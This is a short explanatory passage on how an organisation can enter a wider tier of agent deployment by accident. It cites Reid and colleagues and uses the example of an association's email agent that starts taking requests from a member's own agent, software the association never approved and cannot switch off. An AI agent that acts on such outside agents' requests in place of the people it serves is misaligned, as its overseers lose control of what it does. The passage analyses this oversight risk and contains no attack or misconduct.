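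An organisation can also enter a wider tier without meaning to. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, but they also warn that a customer or supplier may be using an agent of their own. If the association used an agent to answer members' emails, it might assume that people were writing them. Once a member's agent started writing instead, the association's agent would be taking requests from software that the association had never approved and couldn't switch off.
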